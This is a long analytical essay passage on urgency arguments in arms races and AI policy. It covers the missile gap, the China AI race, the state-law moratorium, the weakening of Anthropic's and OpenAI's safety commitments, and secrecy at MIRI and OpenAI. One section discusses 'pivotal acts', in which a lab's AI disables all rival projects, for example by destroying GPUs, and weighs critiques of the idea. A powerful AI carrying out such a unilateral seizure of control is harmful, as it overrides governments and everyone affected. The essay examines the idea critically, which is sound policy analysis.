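Another reader argued that Belfield was judging with hindsight. With so little known about Germany, sceptics could easily have been wrong, and the result would have been a Nazi bomb. Belfield replied that he had already called the scientists "arguably right" given what they knew. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), he and a co-author went further, calling them "surely right" to sprint in 1942. He was interested in how valuable better information would have been, and in the fact that the build-up continued in both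 cases after the information arrived.

This reply shifts the criticism from 1942 to 1944, where it is stronger. A reader named Pablo made the same point about Rotblat, who left because of facts that were also available to his colleagues. Stopping a project after years of work is harder than refusing to start it. One remedy would be to write down at the beginning what evidence would end the project. Belfield was mainly concerned about a future American sprint to AGI out of fear of China, and anyone proposing one could be asked for such a statement in advance.

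### Windows and preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The reasoning behind such wars, which political scientists have studied for decades, is the most dangerous kind of closing-window argument.

In *Causes of War* (1999), Stephen Van Evera argued that war becomes more likely when the balance of power is shifting quickly. The declining side has a "window of opportunity" to fight while it can still win, and a "window of vulnerability" afterwards. He also argued that leaders often imagine or exaggerate these windows, and that such misperceptions cause more trouble than the real balance of power does.

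In 1984, when some Americans feared that a new Soviet missile lead would invite an attack, Richard Ned Lebow published an article asking whether states attack simply because they have a temporary advantage. He argued that history gave little support to this idea. Germany, for example, had an excellent military opportunity in 1905, when Russia was weak after losing a war with Japan, but didn't take it. It went to war in 1914 despite worse prospects, partly because its generals feared that Russia would soon be too strong.

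Van Evera and Lebow can both be right. A shift in power could double the risk of war and still leave war unlikely in any given year. Lebow's argument also casts doubt on whether the Soviet Union would have used its missiles, even if it had built hundreds by 1961. Fears of a missile gap rested partly on the premise that it would, which better photographs couldn't have tested.

The fact that an opportunity is about to disappear can be a bad reason to act on it. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. They were right that the opportunity wouldn't last. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower rejected the idea, the opportunity passed, and the nuclear war that the advocates feared didn't follow. Luck may have contributed, given how close the two countries came to war over Cuba in 1962, but an attack would have guaranteed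 a catastrophe to prevent one that might never happen.

### Whether the cases give a base rate

A base rate is how often claims of a given kind have proved true. A base rate here would be very useful to the laboratory's board, which started by assuming a 20 per cent chance that the window was closing, for no particular reason.

Belfield's essay lists six alarms that he considers definitely or possibly mistaken: the German bomb, the missile gap, the bomber gap, heavy bombers in the 1930s, Iraq's weapons programmes, and the Soviet belief that the United States was secretly keeping biological weapons after renouncing them. The Soviet belief helped to prompt the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also lists one alarm, over battleships, that was perhaps correct. If all six are counted as false, six of the seven alarms were false.

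The number can't serve as a base rate, because Belfield was looking for mistaken races and might have found more correct alarms if he had looked for those. Famous errors are also easier to find than false alarms that everybody ignored or warnings that came true and soon seemed obvious. The Soviet bomb isn't in the count because the mistake there was a lack of alarm.

Choosing a different period can reverse the result. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter reviewed the Pentagon's published forecasts of Soviet forces and found that those from the 1960s had mostly been too low. His count would suggest that American officials habitually underestimated the Soviet threat, whereas a count that began with the missile gap and stopped in 1961 would suggest that they habitually exaggerated it. Treating every forecast as a separate case wouldn't help, because forecasts can share the same mistake.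 The four joint forecasts in the CIA's table were all too high, but they relied on one wrong assumption about one missile, so they are closer to a single error.

A correct warning will also look false in hindsight if a government acts on it and prevents the danger. Claims about AI may be harder to check than claims about missiles. Satellites can photograph a launch site, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, software capabilities are harder to verify and AI advances are relatively easy to fake.

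None of the counts here gives a usable base rate. A better estimate would start with a complete set of warnings, such as every claim in a government's files over 20 years that a rival would overtake it, whether or not the claim proved correct. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how late a prediction could come true and still count as correct. They would also need to check how accurate the reassurances were, because dismissing every alarm would have worked well in 1961 but badly in 1949.

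## Urgency as a reason to race and to drop safeguards

### The national case

The laboratory head's argument is also made about countries, with China as the rival and regulation as the step to skip. The best-known version is *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2027. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give whoever had it a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China was still a serious competitor.

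His best point is about safety. He expected the period around superintelligence's arrival to be volatile and dangerous, and thought that only a healthy lead would give democratic countries a margin for error. A country with only a week's lead may not dare to stop and fix a system that misbehaves, as it could with a year's lead. He also thought American leadership was the only realistic route to an international agreement that would stop the most dangerous AI from spreading. Someone who cares about safety could therefore want the United States to build its lead quickly and use it to be careful later.

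A lead only provides safety if the leader eventually slows down, instead of continuing at full speed because its rival is still close behind. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in being believed, which is a reason to check his forecasts. Lawfare reported that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

American officials have made the argument more briefly. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with President Trump calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect other examples in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, wanted the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks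 of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI to do what people intend. Hegseth openly accepted some risk of misalignment in exchange for speed. He was claiming that *qL* is greater than *rH*, and anyone who doubts this needs to estimate both.

On 13 September 2026, a day after the head of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, Hürriyet Daily News reported, but he opposed any "globalist regulation".

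This version of the argument lacks Aschenbrenner's deadline. If the United States is ahead, and nobody says when the lead will become permanent or what winning means, the argument is a reason to keep investing in AI, but not yet a reason to skip any particular safeguard this year.

Arbel and Tokson think this vagueness is unavoidable. The White House compared the AI race to the space race, which had a clear endpoint in the Moon landing, but AI development has none. Arbel and Tokson argue that a country can turn a temporary military lead into a lasting victory only by disabling its rival for good, whether by conquering it, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it with annihilation. If that is the plan, they say, the public should hear about it. They may be too dismissive of temporary leads, since a two-year military lead could deter an invasion while it lasted. But they accept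 that a lead is worth having, and deny only that it is valuable enough for the government to stop weighing costs against benefits.

The lead would also have to be extraordinarily large. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still didn't get the governments it wanted. He also mentions North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose inhabitants have stone-age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. This example is weaker because industrial countries have little to gain there and haven't tried very hard, as he partly acknowledges.

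It is also unclear whether China is running the same race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz thinks Chinese leaders mostly want particular applications of AI, and Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The missile gap shows how easily people can infer a rival's plans from its abilities. But Chinese priorities could change faster than an American programme could respond, so today's evidence doesn't remove the danger.

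People also disagree about how bad it would be to lose. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* suggests that the usual fears about who controls a technology may not apply after a technological singularity, when AI could make almost anything. For example, a ruler nobody could overthrow would have no need to put opponents in camps. This is a useful challenge to the assumption that *L* is infinite, but it isn't very reassuring, because rulers have persecuted people who posed no threat to them, and abundance wouldn't necessarily stop them.

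### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have prevented states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

Supporters of the moratorium relied heavily on competition with China as an argument. Arbel and Tokson quote the leader of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and a lobbyist who warned that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements for the moratorium used the line "we can't let China get the upper hand".

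The lobbyist had a point that a small company may struggle to follow fifty different sets of rules, but it would struggle just as much if China had no AI industry. Google had already proposed a milder remedy, asking the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models and provide a single national framework. The moratorium would have blocked the state laws without requiring Congress to replace them.

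The moratorium's length and scope didn't fit its supposed purpose either. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". A ten-year moratorium would have lasted until about 2035, so if 2030 was the deadline, supporters needed another reason for the last five years. The urgent argument was about the most advanced systems, but it was used as a reason to leave nearly all AI alone. The provision even covered automated decision systems such as software that screens job applicants, though a state law on hiring software does very little to slow the training of a frontier model.

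### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri, a law professor, calls this kind of trade the Regulation Sacrifice. Its supporters believe that each month gained does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk. Abiri argues that the trade makes sense only if the lead will last, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than the lack of safeguards takes away. He rejects all three assumptions, though his evidence is stronger against some than others.

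To assess whether America's lead in AI lasts, Abiri relies mainly on Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. On a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, even though American private investment in AI was about twelve times China's.

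The gap in scores between a leader and a follower can shrink even when the follower stays just as far behind in time. Suppose the leader scores 70, 90 and 95 in successive years, and the follower gets each of these scores a year later. The gap falls from 20 points to 5, but the follower is still a year behind. Scores on a test like MMLU bunch together in this way once models can answer nearly all the questions. Abiri's figures also stop in early 2025, several generations of models ago. His most striking example is that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a competitive model for $6 million when American companies were spending about $100 million, but, as he notes, the $6 million leaves out most of the development cost.

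Arbel and Tokson cite more direct evidence that knowledge spreads. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors learned from o1's success that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. Anthropic has also accused Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, data they could use to train their own models.

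The effect of a delay depends partly on whether rivals copy the leader. Suppose a rival gets all its advances by copying, and each one reaches it six months late. If the leader stops for two months, the rival keeps copying earlier advances and the lead shrinks to four months. But once the rival reaches the point where the leader stopped, it has nothing new to copy for two months, so the lead returns to six. If the rival does all its own research instead, the lead stays at four. Real rivals do some of each. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) describes the argument that American regulation could slow both countries because Chinese progress is closely tied to American progress. That argument depends on China copying American advances.

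None of this rules out Aschenbrenner's case, in which AI starts improving itself and a short lead suddenly becomes a long one. Arbel and Tokson recognise this possible exception but doubt that the growth would be fast enough, because returns usually diminish and the leader would still need more chips and electricity. They may be right, but evidence about how quickly chatbots caught up with each other can't show what would happen after AI took over the research.

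Most of Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow developers down comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator set up a "sandbox" where companies could test new products under supervision, and these companies got authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 months after a series of reforms that began in 1992.

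These examples show that a regulator can speed up a slow review. In a race, however, the alternative is no review, and a laboratory with a six-month lead couldn't wait 9.9 months. Companies that got into the sandbox may also have been better prepared than others. Abiri presents one survey as early evidence about AI regulation, but the investors surveyed answered questions about digital assets, a term that usually means cryptocurrencies.

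His evidence from China is more relevant. Since 2023 Chinese developers have had to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public, and Baidu's chatbot Ernie waited about six months for approval. This undermines the claim that American companies face rules while their Chinese competitors face none. But it also shows that a badly run review can use up the laboratory head's entire lead. Abiri accepts that some regulation is slow and expensive, and concludes that the design of the rules matters more than whether there are any. That seems right, and it means that the race is not a reason to accept or reject safety rules in general. Reporting test results might take a few days, while getting a licence for each new model might take months.

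**Does speed bring more security?** Abiri argues that unregulated AI would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier now, help small groups build biological weapons later, and eventually produce systems that nobody can control. An adversary could benefit from the first two of these dangers without winning a race, by using American models.

This argument is in some tension with his claim that leads don't last. If AI knowledge spreads within months, somebody who can't get dangerous help from an American model may soon get it from a foreign one, so American rules would only delay the harm. Safeguards that don't depend on who built the model avoid this problem. For example, Abiri suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would stop a would-be attacker no matter which country's AI they had used. Anyone who expects a rival to catch up soon should want more safeguards of this kind, and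 they don't slow AI developers down.

### When racing is the losing move

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help win it. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI at AI Impacts, doubts that the competitors gain by racing. In a 2023 Time essay, she argued that somebody who speeds up in a classic arms race can at least hope to win, whereas the winner of an AI race may be the AI. She compared the developers to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he would sprint more carefully than Bob, who might otherwise go first.

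People often reply that companies are obviously racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answers that the fact that people are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. Chess champions could play chess ferociously at an event where all the prizes were for checkers. Several cities might compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether the horses held treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing another city pull in a horse wouldn't be a good reason to want one.

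The best reply to her comes from an economic model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. As UChicago Harris (2026) summarises it, companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, and taking part at least gives them a chance of winning.

A small example, not taken from their paper, shows how both sides can be right. Suppose each laboratory values winning at 20 and a catastrophe at −100. If one laboratory races alone, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. If two race, the chance is 25 per cent, and each is equally likely to win if no catastrophe occurs. If nobody races, nothing happens.

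| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory races | −17.5 | −4 |
| Laboratory holds back | −20 | 0 |

A laboratory does slightly better by racing if its rival races, and better by holding back if its rival holds back. So a laboratory head can truthfully say "we have to race because they are racing" even though both laboratories would prefer that neither raced. The head would be wrong to add that an agreement is hopeless, because neither side would gain by breaking it as long as each could see the other keeping it.

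The conclusion depends on how much danger the second laboratory adds, which Grace had listed among the things people need to know before they call AI an arms race. If joining the race pushed the chance of catastrophe above about 27 per cent, the laboratory would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. The conclusion also depends on whose gains and losses count. The table includes only the laboratory's own, but most people would share in the catastrophe without getting the prize. If prizes are much larger than in the example, each laboratory may want to race whatever the other does, and an agreement would then need enforcement.

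### The careful developer at the frontier

Many people who work at AI companies believe that AI could kill everyone. They often explain their jobs with an argument much like Aschenbrenner's, except that the reckless rival is another company. They argue that somebody is going to build very powerful AI, so it is better if a careful developer is among the leaders, where it can study the most capable models, influence regulation and set an example. If it fell behind, it would lose these opportunities. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, is the company most closely associated with this view.

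The argument can conflict with safety rules, though it doesn't have to. Abiri notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Senate in 2023 that AI could pose extremely grave threats to national security within two or three years, and that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. In 2025 Anthropic asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment".

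In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy in which it promised to pause developing more powerful models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. It dropped this promise in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor described the change as an easing of restrictions to avoid slowing development, and the newsletter Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new policy, Anthropic wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and regular Risk Reports on its models.

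Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that a company would struggle to meet the old policy's strictest requirements alone.

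This is a closing-window argument, and a fairly good one. In the example above, a laboratory that holds back alone gets the worst result in the table. But a promise to pause was most valuable when pausing would hurt the company, since a company hardly needs a promise to do what is easy. According to UChicago Harris, the economists' model also suggests that a credible commitment to go slower should lead competitors to slow down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published comparable policies within a year of Anthropic's first one. By dropping its pledge, Anthropic avoided being the only company to stop, but it also gave the others less reason to stop.

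The change was also in Anthropic's commercial interest. The company sells access to its models, and customers would leave if competitors' models became much better during a pause. A company that cared only about revenue would have dropped the pledge, but so would one that sincerely believed pausing alone was useless. The decision alone is therefore weak evidence about which description fits Anthropic, or whether its leaders accepted a convenient argument too easily.

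The history of the argument is better evidence. The 2023 policy already allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer, and a 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. So Anthropic's leaders didn't invent this reasoning when the pledge became costly. However, the exception grew from an emergency measure into the normal rule while the cost of pausing was rising. That change is consistent with some influence from commercial pressure, but also with a real increase in competition.

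Internal records could help separate the two explanations. They might show whether Anthropic seriously considered milder changes, such as a promise to pause if its two closest competitors did the same. Someone looking for the safest policy would want to compare these options, whereas someone looking for permission to continue could stop after showing that a lone pause was bad. The records might also show whether Anthropic wrote down what counts as a significant lead before it had to decide whether it had one. If the definition becomes stricter each time Anthropic gets ahead, the condition for a pause will never be met.

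The most informative cases would be ones where strategy and revenue conflict. Suppose Anthropic has a clear lead and finds a serious problem that would take three months to fix. Its stated strategy favours a delay, but it would have a commercial interest in releasing anyway. A single delay would be encouraging, though companies also delay products to protect their reputations, and several did pause some work in 2026 after safety incidents. Releasing without the fix would be strong evidence against the strategic explanation.

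Amodei's call in September 2026 for an industry-wide slowdown is harder to interpret. It fits the strategic explanation, because slowing down together avoids the disadvantage of pausing alone. But UChicago Harris reports Bueno de Mesquita's point that companies may support industry-wide rules for their own benefit, since common limits spare them all an expensive and dangerous competition. Amodei's support for a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be more convincing.

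### OpenAI's rival-release provision

OpenAI had added a narrower exception to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might relax its own requirements. It said it would first confirm that this had happened and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

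OpenAI's exception depends on something a competitor has already done, which outsiders can often check. Anthropic's depends on a judgement, probably made by its own staff, of how far ahead the company is. OpenAI's exception offers better protection against a false deadline, because an executive who merely fears that a competitor is about to release something dangerous can't invoke it. OpenAI also promises a public announcement, so critics would know when to object.

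The reasoning behind it is sound in some cases. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a particular weapon, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to explain it. But the condition about overall risk makes it easy for each company to consider only its own small addition. If a careless release raises the chance of a disaster by 5 percentage points, ten other companies might each judge that relaxing their own safeguards would add only half a point, and together they would double the increase to 10 points.

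The promise to remain more protective than the other developer doesn't set much of a minimum either. If the least careful company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could keep its promise with very weak ones. Anthropic worried that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If every company adopted OpenAI's exception and used it fully, those developers would also set the safety standard.

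### Pivotal acts

A careful developer at the frontier must eventually use its position, because if it only matches its rivals, one of them may still release a system that nobody can control. Some people who worried about this concluded that the first group to build a very powerful AI it could control should use it for a pivotal act, a single step that would stop every other project. The usual example, from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He offered it as a stand-in for whatever the real act would be, not as a plan.

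This is the most extreme closing-window argument in the AI debate. The window is the time between the first such AI and the next, which might be only months, and the loss from missing it is human extinction, which makes almost any other harm look small.

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected partly to the effects of planning a pivotal act. He didn't claim that the act itself would necessarily be impossible or bad. An organisation that intends to shut down everyone else by hacking them, sabotaging their hardware or threatening them will find it hard to cooperate with anybody. Its staff will tend to see outsiders as enemies, and as it grows they may stop trusting one another too. Other developers and governments that learn of the plan have a new reason to build powerful AI first, so that nobody can use it against them, and this speeds up the race that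 the plan was supposed to end.

States might react more violently than companies. Rendall and colleagues think that a nuclear power might risk war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. To outsiders, a laboratory preparing to disable all other AI projects would look much like a country preparing to do so.

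Critch also thought that the usual argument for pivotal acts contained a mistake. The argument is roughly that governments are too slow and divided to stop dangerous AI projects, so the group with the first powerful AI must do it alone. This assumes that the laboratory will gain enormous new abilities while everyone else behaves as they did before powerful AI existed. But an AI able to destroy every GPU could also demonstrate the danger convincingly, or help officials to monitor chips and enforce an agreement. Critch thought it mattered who stopped the projects, and preferred institutions with a recognised right to regulate others.

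Defenders of pivotal acts reply that Critch expects too much of governments. Covid-19 killed millions of people and still didn't lead to a worldwide ban on risky virus research, so a frightening demonstration of AI might not lead to a ban either. These defenders also object to the general distrust of drastic plans that makes Critch's position attractive. The distrust is sensible because most people who think they must break the rules to save the world are wrong. But if a lethal system really will appear within months and nobody else will stop it, a person who rejects drastic plans will die along with everyone else. Distrusting all such plans doesn't help anyone work out whether they are in that situation.

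The reply is correct that the drastic plan is better than doing nothing if every premise is true, but the people who have to decide can't assume that the premises are true. As in the earlier example of ten laboratories deciding separately whether to release a system, the least cautious group could act on a mistaken judgment, and here it would attack all the others unnecessarily.

The harms and benefits also arrive at different times. Suppose a laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of being first, an even chance that its AI will do what it is told on such a difficult task, and an even chance that no government would have acted in time. The plan then helps in 5 per cent of cases. But it creates suspicion as soon as other people learn of it, and that suspicion also affects the other 95 per cent, including cases where an agreement might otherwise have worked. A laboratory could avoid some of this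 harm by keeping its intention secret, but it would then be asking governments and competitors to trust it while preparing to overrule them.

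## Urgency as a reason for secrecy

Suppose the board asks to see the evidence that the rival is six months behind. The laboratory head refuses, saying that the estimate depends on a training method the rival hasn't discovered yet and that a leak would let the rival catch up within weeks. Listeners can usually check a claimed deadline even when they dislike the speaker's proposal, but here the speaker gives the deadline itself as the reason they can't.

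It is sensible to withhold a result if publishing it would help a careless developer build something dangerous. Secrecy can also make public debate too reassuring. Suppose an expert knows that terrorists could make biological weapons more easily than most people think, and someone publishes an article arguing that such weapons are too hard to make to be worth defending against. The expert can't refute the article without explaining how to make the weapons, so it goes unanswered.

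A leader with poor evidence could also refuse to share it. Secrecy spares a speaker awkward questions, keeps valuable methods from competitors and makes the people who claim to know the secret seem more important. A claim that nobody can check may still be true, but it isn't much use as evidence.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor accused AI organisations of exploiting this kind of secrecy in *The AI Timelines Scam*, an essay she posted on LessWrong in July 2019. She had worked from 2015 to 2017 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe.

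Taylor's essay opens with an unnamed organisation, which at least one reader guessed was MIRI. The organisation claims that AGI will probably arrive within 20 years and that many of its reasons are secret, because anyone who learned them could build AGI sooner. A colleague of Taylor's called this "a really good lie", since nobody could disprove it. Taylor thought he had immediately reached the most likely conclusion.

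Her main argument was that anyone who wants a large grant has to show that the project is worth the money, and an AI project is worth more if AI is achievable soon. She gave the example of Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his team would simulate a human brain by 2019. By her account, his Human Brain Project received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union and failed. Fear of a rival can also attract money, as it did with the missile gap and the Fifth Generation project. Taylor had heard people say that they must develop AGI before DeepMind or China did, and that they must discuss strategy in private so that others didn't get the wrong ideas. She pointed out that people who say others will build a deadly weapon are also laying claim to the resources to build one themselves.

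She also thought AI researchers punished their critics. They had shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he attacked their methods in 1965, and in 2018 they were rude to the psychologist Gary Marcus, who said the current methods couldn't reason. This was her weakest evidence. As one reader pointed out, researchers criticised Dreyfus because they thought AGI was close, whereas they criticised Marcus for pretending that anyone serious thought it was. One researcher she quoted said she had taken his remark slightly out of context, and she added a note linking to his reply.

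Taylor claimed that social and financial pressures make people predict AGI too early. She thought the effect was large, citing a survey in which 73 per cent of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. She closed by saying that she didn't deny that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, was a major advance or that it would change the world within 20 years. She wasn't certain that AGI would take longer than 20 years, and allowed that some researchers might have private evidence that it would come sooner, though she thought this unlikely. She also didn't think that most of the people involved were consciously lying. She mainly blamed motivated reasoning, and accepted that many people were sincerely confused.

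### The replies

Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam". He said Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was probably biased like everyone else. Taylor answered that she didn't know how aware the financier Bernie Madoff had been that he was lying, but he had run a pyramid scheme either way. Madoff is an awkward example, because he told a court in 2009 that he had known he was committing a crime. Alexander seems to be right about the word. People who hear of a scam look for a liar, and if they don't find one, they may conclude that the estimates are sound. Taylor's own diagnosis was motivated reasoning, so someone with no stake in the answer should look at the evidence.

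His second objection was that she had only looked for bias on one side. He compared this to calling the Democratic Party a scam because families and advertisements influence its voters, without checking whether the same was true of Republicans. He thought she could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines, in which case hers shouldn't change anyone's mind.

Taylor replied that she couldn't have written that essay without lying. She accepted that people feel pressure to hold conventional opinions, including the opinion that AGI is far away, but said that courts don't give up just because lawyers can argue for anything, since some cases are stronger than others.

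Other readers made a fairly good case for the opposite bias, toward long timelines. The field had been through "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew, and researchers who remembered them saw long timelines as the respectable view. One reader listed eminent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had said AGI was far off. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing.

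Alexander had also observed that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, so business motives didn't explain their views. Sarah Constantin, another writer on the site, replied that nonprofits and academics have even more reason than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous. They sell advice, she argued, and people need advice about a technology with great opportunities and great risks. Her point extends Taylor's suspicion to safety organisations and to professors who warn about AI.

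The essay gave no probability for AGI within 20 years and no estimate of the size of the distortion. The discussion became more useful when it turned to a preliminary model Taylor had used. The model gave a 99 per cent probability that training a human-level AI would take over 10,000 times as many lifetimes of experience as the program AlphaZero had needed games of Go. One reader put the probability nearer 50 per cent and thought the model's figure was mostly guesswork. Later evidence could settle this disagreement, unlike one about motives.

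### How the charge has aged

Taylor attacked the claim that AGI would probably arrive by about 2039. Nobody can yet say whether that claim was true, but opinion has moved a long way towards it. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Lifland now give median dates before 2030 for AI that could take over much of AI research, and Hinton and Bengio no longer think AGI is far off. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that people used to argue over whether AGI might arrive within a couple of decades or whether preparing for it was a waste of time. A reader objected in the EA Forum thread *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack* that timelines had shortened mainly among the people she knew in technology.

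Some commenters on Taylor's essay have changed their minds. One wrote six years later that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that the people promoting AI in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that most others underrated it.

None of this disproves the distortion Taylor described, since motivated reasoners can be right. But she wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for AGI arriving soon had merit. Her suspicion therefore depended partly on a technical judgement that now looks much weaker. If an organisation had good reasons to expect rapid progress, we have less reason to attribute its forecast to its need for money.

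Taylor hadn't withdrawn the charge two years later. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021), she recalled that early in 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI was between 5 and 15 years away. Someone she knew had noticed that his own estimates only got shorter, and decided to move straight to the estimate he expected to reach. This can be good reasoning, because someone who can predict how evidence will change their estimate should change it now. But it would be a mistake if his estimates were shrinking because his friends' estimates were.

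She also wrote that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders' timelines shortened. It told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, and to go instead through an executive who could connect people with similar projects. When she wanted to publish her own estimate of when AI would arrive, people discouraged her, saying that serious discussion of the subject would make it arrive sooner. She later published forecasts and invited readers to judge how dangerous the forecasts were. This is one person's recollection, and Alexander disputed other parts of her account. Readers also defended the internal rules, pointing out that intelligence agencies routinely tell people only what their work requires. But agencies accept that this practice slows them down, which is a serious drawback for researchers who think they have very little time.

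A comment under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* describes similar caution among advisers to a large charitable funder. At a confidential talk in 2018, the hosts said they took short timelines seriously but insisted that nobody repeat this. They feared outsiders would learn that AI was important enough to get involved with but not that it was dangerous. The secrecy had some justification, because news of an opportunity may well spread faster than news of its risks. But because the secret was a conclusion rather than a technique, people who disagreed with some influential advisers about timelines had no chance to correct them.

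### Sutskever's email

OpenAI's founders announced the organisation in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would share its research. A few weeks later, Elon Musk, a co-founder, forwarded his colleagues an essay by Alexander that questioned whether AI research should be open. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied on 2 January 2016. He accepted that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He concluded that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He also wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk answered "Yup".

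The email set out a plan to withhold research later, which the public didn't know about at first. OpenAI's charter acknowledged in 2018 that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. The email itself became public only in March 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, and OpenAI released it to show that he had agreed.

Sutskever gave the safety reason years before OpenAI had a product to protect, which is decent evidence that he meant it. But he also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI benefited from openness while it needed to attract researchers, and it stood to benefit from secrecy once it had something competitors wanted. The policy could still be right even if it suited OpenAI's interests at each stage, but that overlap is a reason to compare when OpenAI became less open with when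 its research became more dangerous and when it became more profitable.

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

MIRI adopted a stricter policy in November 2018. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually base such a decision on a specific benefit it expected for safety. It was trying to find new foundations for AI that people could understand, and it worried that the same insights might help somebody build more powerful AI. It also wanted its researchers to be free to follow an idea without first deciding whether it was safe to share.

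In *2018 Update*, MIRI's director, Nate Soares (2018), gave urgency as a reason for hiring quickly. He wrote that "haste is essential" because AGI was a likely cause of catastrophe and the speed of recent progress had alarmed many of his colleagues. He admitted that outsiders would have to judge the new work mostly by abstract arguments rather than demonstrations. Secrecy can work against haste, because it keeps out critics who can sometimes find in a week a mistake that insiders would pursue for years.

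The caution was probably sincere. Soares quotes Anna Salamon, then on MIRI's board, recalling that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure an earlier result wasn't dangerous before releasing it. The result was a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, with no practical engineering in it. An organisation that worries about such a result isn't inventing a pretext, though its threshold for danger may be too low.

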